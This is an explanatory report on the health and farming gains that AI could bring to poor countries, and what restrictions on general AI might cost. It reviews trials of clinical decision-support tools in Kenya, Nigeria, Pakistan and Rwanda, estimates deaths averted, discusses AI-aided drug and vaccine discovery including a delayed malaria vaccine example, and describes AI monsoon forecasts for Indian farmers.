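*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the assistant's introduction in 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, and the study compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the assistant, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, which followed a month of practice, clinicians with the assistant made 32% fewer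 errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

These percentages imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so Korom and colleagues calculate that the assistant would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of them. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

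The patients did not report a clear difference. When Penda called them eight days later, 3.8% of the assisted group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. Chance could easily explain that gap, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients are also poor judges of their treatment. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere than other patients, perhaps because they had wanted a medicine and received one.

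Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial of the same assistant in all 16 clinics, randomising 103 clinical officers and enrolling 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the other patients.

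The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the assisted patients but only 9% of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could not distinguish a small benefit from none. The records improved again, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the assistant.

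A trial of this size can also miss benefits that are large but rare. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinical officer who sent an infant with a suspected heart defect to a specialist after an AI Consult alert. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Such a case may matter more than hundreds of corrected prescriptions, but it barely changes a failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

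### Existing general models: a second opinion in Kano

The Penda physicians rated written records, and an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will improve the records even if the care stays the same. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health extension worker saw each of 660 patients and drafted a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. The model was o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient independently, treated them, and compared the worker's two plans without being told which was which.

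After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them give better care. But the doctors found some error in 64% of the original plans and judged the revised plans barely better. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while tests that the doctors thought useless became more common.

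Abaluck and colleagues also asked the doctors how much healthy life each patient would lose if the clinic followed the health worker's plan instead of the doctor's. The average loss under the health workers' original plans was 1,018 hours, or about 42 days. The model's advice reduced this by about six days, but the margin of error was 29 days, so the benefit was not distinguishable from zero. Few studies of language models measure the benefit in DALYs.

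Laboratory results suggest the same. About 11% of the women and men tested for anaemia had it, but health workers had ordered a test for hardly any of those who did. After the model's feedback, they ordered anaemia tests for about five more patients per 100, nearly all of whom did not have anaemia. They also dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative.

For 59 of the patients, senior academic doctors also compared the plans from the written notes alone. They found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans, but the doctors who had met these patients found no significant difference. The academics may have been better judges of long-term risk, especially from high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement. Still, the disagreement is a reason to treat Penda's 13% and 16% as upper estimates of the improvement in care. A repeat of the study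 today might well find a larger improvement, though, because o1-mini is much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Existing general models: written cases and questions

Language models look most impressive in tests that don't involve examining a patient. In Pakistan, a team led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi gave 58 doctors 20 hours of training in using AI and then up to six written cases each. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the doctors who could consult GPT-4o scored 71% for their reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 43%. GPT-4o alone scored about 11 points higher than the doctors who used it. But Qazi told LUMS, the university in Lahore where the team works, that the doctors beat the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs or context it had missed.

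For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda about the kinds of patients they see. Experts then scored how five language models and local doctors and nurses answered a sample of about 500 questions. All five models scored higher than the clinicians, and the best, Google's Gemini 2, beat the doctors by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. An answer cost less than half a cent from a model and $5.43 from a doctor. The clinicians lost the most points for leaving things out because they wrote briefly, though a busy health worker might prefer a brief answer.

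A Chinese trial tested a chatbot on the public instead. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports that among 2,113 people, those who used the chatbot to prepare for a consultation scored 2.95 on health awareness, against 2.34 for those who had only the consultation. Better awareness could lead people to seek care sooner, but higher awareness scores do not show that their health improved.

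### Ignored advice, misplaced trust and local languages

Good advice helps patients only if clinicians act on it. In the first month at Penda, clinicians with the assistant left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, almost as often as clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate among clinicians with the assistant fell to 20%. An infant with low oxygen died after the assistant had repeatedly recommended oxygen. Warnings did not always appear at that early stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

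The later trial applied no such pressure. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinical officers followed 195 of the warnings fully and 573 in part, and ignored 232. The panel thought the officer's response was not justified in 716 cases.

Clinicians can also trust the advice too much. In another Pakistani trial, 44 doctors with the same training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six answers. These doctors named the right main diagnosis in 76% of cases, against 90% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the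 doctors chose to look at the advice. In Kano, the health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones.

A human check therefore adds less safety than it seems to, particularly where the person checking has little training. A more accurate model would also be worth more in Kano than in a teaching hospital, because fewer people in Kano can catch its mistakes.

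The assistant can also make visits longer. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it. An extra 3.4 minutes per visit over 400,000 visits would add up to about 22,700 hours, roughly what 11 clinicians work in a year. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may fade with practice.

When Rutunda and colleagues put questions in Kinyarwanda, four of the five models scored only 0.15 points lower on average and still beat the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron, a specialist medical model, gave unusable answers. The test was easier than use in a village would be, though. Health workers recorded their questions aloud, but nurses threw out 1,534 of the 7,143 as unclear or incomplete, and linguists corrected the transcripts. An assistant in daily use would have to work from the raw recordings. Two studies should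 help show how well that works. The health non-profit PATH's *CHEWA* project is evaluating a voice assistant for Nigerian extension workers, and *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record real consultations in Rwanda.

### Future models: a projection from simulated cases

Newer systems are much better at diagnosis than the ones in these trials. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in Science in which MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored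 47%.

The results show that general AI has a good deal of diagnostic skill that clinics in poor countries do not yet use. Any estimate of how much would reach patients is a projection, because the cases were simulated. In a simulation, the right questions always get clear answers and the right tests always return results. In practice, a mother in Kano may not mention that her child stopped drinking yesterday, and the clinic may have no scanner. Abaluck and colleagues found that missing information was only part of the problem. When they gave their model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Simulated cases also end at the diagnosis, but real patients still have to find the drug or pay for the bus to the hospital.

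### From fewer errors to fewer deaths

An error causes a death only if the patient has a dangerous condition and the right care would have saved them. To prevent that death, the AI assistant must detect the error, the clinician must act on it, the patient must get the treatment in time, and the treatment must work. An estimate should multiply together the share of cases that pass each step.

The estimate starts from the Penda trial, in which six of 9,691 patients died. The same rate over 400,000 visits would mean about 250 deaths a year. Six deaths is a small basis for an estimate, and the trial excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival. The shares in the table are assumptions chosen to show the method.

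| Step | Assumed share | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die within 14 days | | 250 |
| The clinician made an error that mattered | 50% | 125 |
| The assistant notices it | 70% | 88 |
| The clinician acts on the warning | 50% | 44 |
| The patient gets the right treatment in time | 60% | 26 |
| The treatment saves the patient | 50% | 13 |

On these assumptions, an existing general model would avert 13 deaths a year, or one for roughly every 2,200 treatment errors avoided. That ratio is plausible because most errors in primary care are things like prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold. Assuming that 13% fewer treatment errors meant 13% fewer deaths would have given an estimate of 33 deaths averted.

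Even so, the assistant could be a bargain. Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of the model at four cents a patient, or $16,000 a year for all of Penda's visits, which comes to about $1,200 per death averted. They also found that patients of assisted officers spent 15 cents less on antibiotics. Most of the expense comes from things other than the model, such as electronic records, training and support. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that the two organizations plan to spend $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, or $50,000 per clinic.

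A better model would raise the share of errors that the assistant detects. If it detected 95% instead of 70%, it would avert about 18 deaths. Compared with that, a freeze would result in about five more deaths and a withdrawal in about 18 more. If clinicians also came to trust the assistant and acted on 80% of its warnings, it would avert about 28 deaths. At Penda, where every clinic has a pharmacy and a laboratory, the weakest step measured so far is the clinician's response to a warning.

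In many public clinics, the main constraint is more likely to be treatment. If only 20% of patients there could get the right drug or a hospital bed in time, and the other shares stayed the same, the existing model would avert about four deaths instead of 13. In the same clinics, a model that noticed every error would avert 12 or 13 deaths if clinicians acted on every warning, about as many as the existing model averts in a clinic that has drugs in stock.

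## Estimating gains from new medicines and vaccines

An assistant like Penda's helps clinicians use existing treatments. General AI might also help scientists develop new ones, and its supporters expect the largest health gains from this work. A good vaccine can save a child in a village without a doctor. But researchers know much more about how AI speeds up laboratory work than about how much sooner it gets products to patients, and most candidate products fail.

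### Disease burden and research spending

Tuberculosis killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, 35% fewer than in 2015 (Shetty, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, 2026). Malaria killed about 610,000 in 2024, slightly more than the year before (Global Issues, *Malaria*, 2025). Africa had 95% of the malaria deaths (allAfrica, *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals*, 2026), and most were of young children.

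Neglected tropical diseases are a group of at least 21 conditions, including sleeping sickness and river blindness, that are common in the world's poorest regions. They disable far more people than they kill. WHO's *World NTD Day 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.4 billion people needed treatment or prevention for at least one of them at the end of 2024. The figures below for deaths and DALYs from these diseases come from allAfrica's *Global Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Continues Despite Challenges*.

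| Disease | Deaths a year | DALYs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.13 million (2025) | About 40 million (rough calculation) |
| Malaria | 610,000 (2024) | 55 million (2021) |
| Neglected tropical diseases | 119,000 (2021) | 14 million (2021) |

The DALY figure for tuberculosis is based on an assumed 35 years of life lost per death and excludes illness among survivors. Malaria causes more DALYs with fewer deaths because it kills people so young. Its DALY figure comes from *Global, regional, and national disease burden of arthropod-borne diseases*, which gives a range from 22 million to 108 million. The malaria death and DALY figures come from different statistical models, and dividing DALYs by deaths gives an implausibly high 90 lost years per death, so an estimate should take both figures from the same model.

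Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors, says in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* that neglected tropical diseases make up roughly 12% of the global disease burden but get less than 1% of research spending. The 12% is far too high for the diseases in the table's last row, which account for 14 million of the roughly 2.9 billion DALYs the world loses each year, or about 0.5%. Adding malaria and tuberculosis raises the share to only about 4%.

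The 12% is consistent with a much broader group of diseases than neglected tropical diseases alone. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit developer, cites a figure of 11% for 2010 that covers malaria, tuberculosis, 17 neglected tropical diseases, 11 diarrhoeal diseases and 19 other diseases of poverty. Applying the 12% only to neglected tropical diseases would overstate the possible gain more than twentyfold.

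Of the 336 entirely new drugs that regulators approved between 2000 and 2011, only four were for DNDi's broad group of neglected diseases, and none of the four treated tuberculosis. Research on neglected diseases received $4.17 billion in 2023, almost $650 million less than in 2018, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). That is about 1% of the several hundred billion dollars that companies and governments spend on health research, and it includes work on HIV, which DNDi's group leaves out. Tuberculosis research received $806 million, against a target of $5 billion a year, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025).

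### From target to approved product

Drug developers usually start with a target, such as a protein that the malaria parasite needs to survive. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it, then alter the molecule until it works at a low dose without poisoning the patient. After animal tests, Phase 1 trials check safety in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works in perhaps a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials usually compare it with existing treatment in many more patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

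Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the times and success rates below in 2010. The figures cover all diseases. Drugs for infections tend to succeed more often, because a compound that kills a microbe in a dish has a fair chance of killing it in a patient.

| Stage | Years | Success rate | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 | 80% | Predict the target's shape, rank millions of compounds |
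| Improve the molecule | 3.5 | 64% | Design variants, predict which will be toxic |
| Animal tests | 1 | 69% | Replace some tests with predictions |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | Suggest doses, draft the trial plan |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | Help choose better targets at the start |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | Choose trial sites, find eligible patients |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% | Draft and check the application |
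| Whole process | 13.5 | 4% | |

The animal tests and the last four stages together take nine years in this table. Barofsky and Schneider give a similar average of eight years in *Promoting private sector involvement in neglected tropical disease research and development*. If AI made everything before the animal tests instantaneous, a drug would still take about nine years. If AI halved the time those early stages take, which is closer to what developers report, it would save a little over two years.

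Reducing the failure rate could be worth more than speeding up development. At an overall success rate of 4%, developers need to start about 24 programmes to get one approved drug. If better drug targets raised the Phase 2 success rate from 34% to 50%, they would need about 16. A non-profit with a fixed budget could then produce almost 50% more drugs, even if each took just as long.

So far AI seems to have improved the design of molecules more than the choice of targets. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed AI-discovered drugs that had entered trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded, far above the usual rate. In Phase 2, where failures usually occur because blocking the drug's target doesn't help patients, four out of ten succeeded, about the usual rate. The sample is small, and few of the drugs were for diseases of the poor.

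### Candidates that AI has found or designed

The best-known drug candidates against resistant bacteria come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2020, a team there trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped *E. coli* from growing. The team then used the network to rank about 6,000 known compounds and identified an abandoned diabetes drug, which it named halicin. Halicin killed tuberculosis bacteria in a dish and cured mice of a resistant *Acinetobacter* infection. The network then scored more than 100 million other molecules within days. The team tested 23 of these, and eight worked against bacteria.

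Five years later, MIT researchers used AI to design new molecules, whereas the halicin team had searched existing ones. Their programs generated more than 36 million candidates, and chemists made 24 of them. Seven killed bacteria, and the two best worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a resistant form of staphylococcus.

For tuberculosis, Microsoft and the Global Health Drug Discovery Institute in Beijing built a model called TamGen, which generates molecular structures much as a language model generates text. In 2024 they reported 14 compounds that blocked ClpP, an enzyme the bacterium needs. None of the compounds from these three projects had entered human trials at publication.

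Malaria researchers have used AI mainly to aid existing projects. Matthew Higgins's group at Oxford used AlphaFold to help map a protein that the parasite needs to reproduce inside the mosquito. A vaccine against that protein would stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria. In Cape Town, the non-profit Ersilia and the drug discovery centre H3D trained models on H3D's own results to predict which compounds would act on malaria or tuberculosis. The models need little computing power and let chemists skip many unpromising tests.

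Ganaplacide, the most advanced new malaria drug, was developed without AI. It came from a conventional search through 2.3 million compounds. In November 2025, Novartis announced that a combination containing it had cured 97% of patients in a Phase 3 trial, compared with 94% for the standard treatment. The drug matters because the parasite is becoming resistant to current medicines in parts of Africa. Resistance also makes any delay more harmful, since patients who wait for a new drug may have to rely on an old one that is becoming less effective.

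Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a fatal lung-scarring disease, is the clearest case of an AI-designed drug that has reached patients. AI greatly shortened the laboratory work. The company took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate, compared with more than four years in Paul's figures. But AI hardly shortened the trials, and the company then took over four years to publish results from a 71-patient trial. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost some.

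### Amodei's case for a compressed century

The boldest forecast comes from Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that works like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the forecast includes preventing and treating nearly all infectious diseases.

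Amodei claims that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of these are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they depend on talent more than on money or luck, because the same few people often make several of them. Many also came years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If talent is the constraint, a very large supply of it could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

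He accepts that greater intelligence would not make cells grow faster, so he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. But many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. This is a good answer to the objection that each experiment takes a fixed time, because a hundred eight-year projects can all finish in eight years if somebody pays for them.

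Amodei also expects faster trials, because many current trials are large only to measure small benefits. Larger benefits can indeed be detected with fewer patients. Suppose that 10% of untreated patients die. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to detect a fall to 8%, but only about 100 to detect a fall to 1%. Amodei points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and thinks a delay of about a year per drug is realistic.

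The argument is weaker for diseases that develop slowly. COVID was spreading so fast that the vaccine trials had enough cases within months, and governments had paid for factories in advance. In a trial of M72, a tuberculosis vaccine, only about six in 1,000 unvaccinated participants fell ill each year, so testing even a perfect vaccine would have required thousands of participants and a long wait. Malaria vaccines are easier to test because researchers can safely infect volunteers and then treat them, which shows within weeks whether a vaccine protects adults. They still have to test it in small children, who have the most to gain.

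Amodei is optimistic about health in poor countries and less sure about their growth. He writes that medical advances are generally put to use once developed, and he expects AI's advances to reach the developing world quickly. He warns that people who are behind won't fully catch up in the first few years, and that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if rich countries took most of the gains. His forecast therefore depends on effort by companies and governments as well as on AI.

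### Money and the delay before poor countries benefit

A company that develops a malaria drug can't charge most patients enough to recover the cost of development. The Center for Global Development points out that donors also tend to bargain down the price once a drug works, which makes companies less willing to invest. Duke University (2022) puts the cost of a successful new drug at more than $1 billion. The main American reward for a tropical-disease drug is a voucher for faster review of another product, which companies can sell for about $100 million. If AI halved the cost of development, the voucher would cover about a fifth of it.

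Rethink Priorities concludes that AI drug discovery will continue to favour profitable diseases unless governments or donors change the incentives. Devex's *GenAI for global health*, however, suggests that cheaper and more accurate searches could make neglected diseases less risky to work on. Both could be right. Cheaper discovery would help a non-profit like DNDi more than a large company, because DNDi chooses its diseases by need and has less money to spend.

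A shortage of money can delay a promising vaccine, as it did with M72. The trial mentioned above found in 2018 that M72 roughly halved the rate of tuberculosis among infected adults. Phase 3 did not begin until 2024, after the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British charity, had agreed to provide $550 million. Starting it required no new scientific idea. If AI had designed M72 four years sooner, the vaccine might simply have gone longer without a sponsor.

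Medicines and vaccines can also take decades to reach poor countries after approval. The United States licensed a hepatitis B vaccine in 1981. It prevents an infection that often leads to liver cancer in middle age, and sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia had the most to gain. But three doses of the early vaccine cost around $100. About 1% of the world's infants were getting all three doses by 1990, and about 30% by 2000. Coverage in the poorest countries rose mainly after 2000, when Gavi, a fund backed by governments and the Gates Foundation, began buying the vaccine for them. Worldwide coverage passed 80% in the 2010s.

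Amodei is right that people eventually used the vaccine, but millions of children in poor countries caught the virus in the meantime. The delay fits DNDi's observation that new technologies take "a decade or two" to reach the Global South. Products for diseases that rich countries don't have may never reach it, because nobody develops them.

Like slow uptake, a fixed wait after approval would not reduce the forgone gain. But there would be no gain to forgo if something other than approval determined when poorer countries got a medicine or vaccine. Even if the hepatitis B vaccine had been ready in 1977, the poorest countries would probably still have waited for Gavi's money in 2000.

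Recent medicines and vaccines have reached poorer countries at very different speeds. RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, dates from 1987, but the WHO recommended it for wide use only in 2021, according to allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026). Countries then moved fairly quickly, and 25 are now introducing malaria vaccines to protect 10 million children a year, according to the WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, arrived much faster. American regulators approved it in June 2025, and the first doses reached Zambia and Eswatini that November because donors had arranged to buy them.

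### Which stages need general AI

The candidates described above came from models that handle only proteins or molecules. A ban that spared narrow AI would let chemists keep their tools for predicting structures, screening compounds and designing molecules. General AI matters more for work that requires reading widely and deciding what to do next, such as choosing a target or working out why an experiment failed.

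Amodei, like Barnett, expects much more from general AI than from narrow tools such as AlphaFold. His tenfold speed-up depends on a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, have robots or human assistants run them, and invent new methods.

Early versions of such agents exist. Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse built on general language models, searched the literature for ways to treat a common cause of blindness and proposed experiments for people to run. It then analysed the results and suggested ripasudil, an existing eye drug. The whole process took about two and a half months. Google's AI co-scientist, built on Gemini, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which matters for drug resistance. Scientists at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same answer and had not yet published it, though one of their earlier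 papers contained part of the idea.

General models also produced major mathematical results in 2026, including solutions to famous problems that had gone unsolved for decades. These results are good evidence that the models can now have original ideas, the part of Amodei's argument that sceptics used to doubt most. They are weaker evidence about medicine. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so a system can try thousands of approaches and discard the bad ones. But nobody can yet check by computer whether a molecule damages a child's liver, and each wrong guess takes months and costs money. The mathematical results therefore suggest large gains in choosing targets and planning experiments, and much smaller ones in trials.

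The effect of a ban on these gains depends on its wording. Amodei's geniuses would probably fall under any ban on superintelligence, so even a ceiling ban could rule out the compressed century, though it would still allow better versions of Robin. A freeze would leave scientists with the agents they have, which can already search literature, draft trial plans and prepare regulatory documents. A withdrawal would remove those agents too.

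A limit on training compute could also restrict narrow AI. Training AlphaFold 2 took a few times 10²¹ operations, well under the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would require permission. But ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took slightly more than the treaty's absolute limit of 10²⁴, and Evo 2, which analyzes and generates DNA sequences, took about twice the limit. Neither model can do general language tasks such as writing an email. Without an exemption for such models, a treaty meant to stop general AI would also stop their successors.

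### Worked example: a malaria vaccine four years earlier

Suppose general AI helped researchers develop a better malaria vaccine, saving three years in the laboratory and one year in trials and paperwork. The vaccine would then arrive at the start of 2038 instead of 2042. This example uses real burden figures, but the dates and time savings are assumptions.

Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. About 580,000 of them died in Africa, and roughly three-quarters of those, or about 435,000, were children under five. If the vaccine reached 60% of children and halved deaths among them, it would avert about 130,000 deaths a year at full use. Under the rule for delayed gains, a four-year delay would result in 520,000 more deaths. With 80 or more years of healthy life lost per child, the loss would exceed 40 million DALYs.

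This assumes that malaria deaths stay at their 2024 level. They may well fall, because existing vaccines are spreading and other tools already prevent many deaths. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the malaria response averted more than a million deaths in 2024. If malaria deaths fell by 4% a year, about as fast as tuberculosis deaths fell between 2015 and 2025, the new vaccine would have fewer deaths to prevent when it arrived. With uptake spread evenly over eight years, the loss would shrink to about 230,000 lives.

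Narrow AI might also account for part of the time saved. One case in the table is calculated under the assumption that narrow AI alone would bring the vaccine forward by a year and a half.

| Case | Deaths not averted because of the ban |
|---|---|
| Four-year delay, malaria deaths stay level | 520,000 |
| Four-year delay, malaria deaths fall 4% a year | 230,000 |
| The same, but narrow AI saves 1.5 of the four years | 150,000 |
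| Donors' money, not approval, sets the date of the rollout | 0 |
| Twenty-year delay, malaria deaths fall 4% a year | 860,000 |

The last case is closer to what Amodei has in mind, a vaccine that humans alone would not invent for a generation. The length of the delay is also the figure with the least evidence. The estimate for a single laboratory project should be much smaller than any of these. If a project has a 4% chance of producing an approved vaccine, the expected loss in the third case is about 6,000 lives.

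## Estimating gains in farming

Useful information can reach a farmer much sooner than a new vaccine can reach a patient, because a weather forecast needs no clinical trials and costs almost nothing to send. Many people could benefit, since farming employs about 40% of workers in poor countries and produces roughly a fifth of GDP (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025, *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*).

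### Why information is worth money

Smallholders make most of their decisions before they know how the season will turn out. A farmer who plants just after steady rain begins gets the longest growing season, but if the first showers stop, her seedlings die and she has to buy seed again. If she expects a short season, she may choose a fast-ripening variety that yields less in a good year. She needs to know which pest is eating her maize before she pays for a spray. If she spreads fertilizer just before a downpour, she wastes it. At harvest, knowing the price in town helps her bargain with the trader who comes to her farm.

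Information is worth money only if it changes a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planting today earns a farmer $300 if the rain continues and loses her $100 if it stops, while waiting two weeks earns $200 either way. Planting today earns more on average only if the chance of continued rain is above 75%. She puts it at 60%, so she waits and earns $200. A perfect forecast would let her plant early in six years out of ten and wait in the other four, for an average of $260, so it would be worth $60 a year. Suppose instead that the forecast is imperfect and puts the chance at 90% in half of all years and 30% in the rest. She would plant early only in the 90% years and average $230 overall, so the forecast would be worth $30 a year. A forecast that only moved her estimate between 50% and 70% would be worth nothing, however accurate it was, because she would wait every year anyway.

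### Narrow AI: weather models

Traditional weather forecasts come from models that divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each box, step by step. This takes a supercomputer, which most poor countries can't afford. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that in some poor countries, the forecast for tomorrow is less accurate than a rich country's forecast for next week.

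An AI weather model learns from decades of weather records. In training, it takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state a few hours later and adjusts its settings to reduce the error. To forecast two weeks ahead, it runs many times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Several of these models are free to download and some run on a desktop computer, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). One of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, beat physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures.

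GraphCast is clearly narrow AI. Google trained it on 32 chips for about four weeks, using roughly 10²² operations. That is a hundredth of the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, though close to the level at which developers would need approval.

For Indian farmers, the most useful forecast is the date when steady monsoon rain will reach their district. Masiwal and colleagues tested how well six AI models and a leading European physics model predict this date. Up to 15 days ahead, most of the models were about two days more accurate than a guess based on the historical average. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most matched that guess or did worse. The physics model did about as well as the best AI models, so AI's main advantage for this task is its low cost.

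Farmers also know whether the rain has already started, which the historical average leaves out. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an area still waiting for rain on June 26. The historical dates alone put the chance of onset in the next week at 9%, because the rain has usually arrived by then. For a farmer who can see that it hasn't, the chance is 42%. A forecast is useful only if it improves on these updated odds, and at longer lead times the AI models alone did not. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined two of the models with the updated odds. On a standard measure of accuracy, the combined forecast beat those odds by about 15% one week ahead and by less at up to four weeks.

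### The monsoon forecasts in India

India's agriculture ministry sent the combined forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. A pilot the year before had reached 9.45 million, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. PxD is a non-profit that helped design and deliver the messages.

The 2025 season was a good test of the AI forecasts. The monsoon reached Kerala, in the far south, by May 24, and news reports suggested that it would be early everywhere. Then it stalled for almost three weeks. The AI forecasts had predicted the pause, and farmers had no other warning. Anyone who planted early because of the news from Kerala risked losing their seed.

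The India Meteorological Department launched its own AI forecasts of when the monsoon will begin in May 2026. They cover 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, and give the odds up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Good forecasts should have been especially valuable that year, because the monsoon came late and erratic June rain left farmers less time to sow (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*).

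It is less clear how much farmers gained. In phone surveys after the 2025 forecasts, between 31% and 52% of farmers in two states reported changing their planting decisions (Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025)). But the callers worked for government call centres, and some farmers may have given the answer they thought the government wanted. The surveys also had no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year anyway. PxD ran a randomised comparison of 2,058 farmers in Odisha but has not posted results. All the farmers got the forecast by text and some also got recorded calls, so the comparison can show only what the calls added.

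### The Telangana trial

The best evidence on how farmers use a forecast of the monsoon's onset comes from a 2022 trial by Burlig and colleagues in the southern state of Telangana. They sampled about five farmers in each of 250 villages. In 100 randomly chosen villages, they offered farmers a forecast in early May, about 40 days before the monsoon. They offered farmers in another 50 villages insurance against a late monsoon, and those in the remaining 100 got neither. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the forecast was for first rains between June 11 and 19, then a dry spell, then steady rain after June 29.

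Before giving the forecast, interviewers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when they expected the monsoon. The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who expected early rain and good news for those who expected late rain. Burlig and colleagues compared each group with farmers who had similar expectations in the villages without forecasts.

| What farmers had expected | Land planted | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | Farm profit |
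|---|---|---|---|
| Early rain | Down 22% | No clear change | Down $401 |
| Average rain | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Late rain | Up 21% | Up 31% | No clear change |

Farmers believed the forecast and acted on it. Those who got good news were 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop. But they spent about $440 more and did not clearly earn more, partly because floods in early July damaged crops on more than half of the farms. Among farmers without flood losses, those who got good news harvested 57% more. Their profits appeared to rise by about $500, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. Profits fell by $401 among farmers who got bad news, but that estimate was also uncertain, and some of them may have made up for it with other work.

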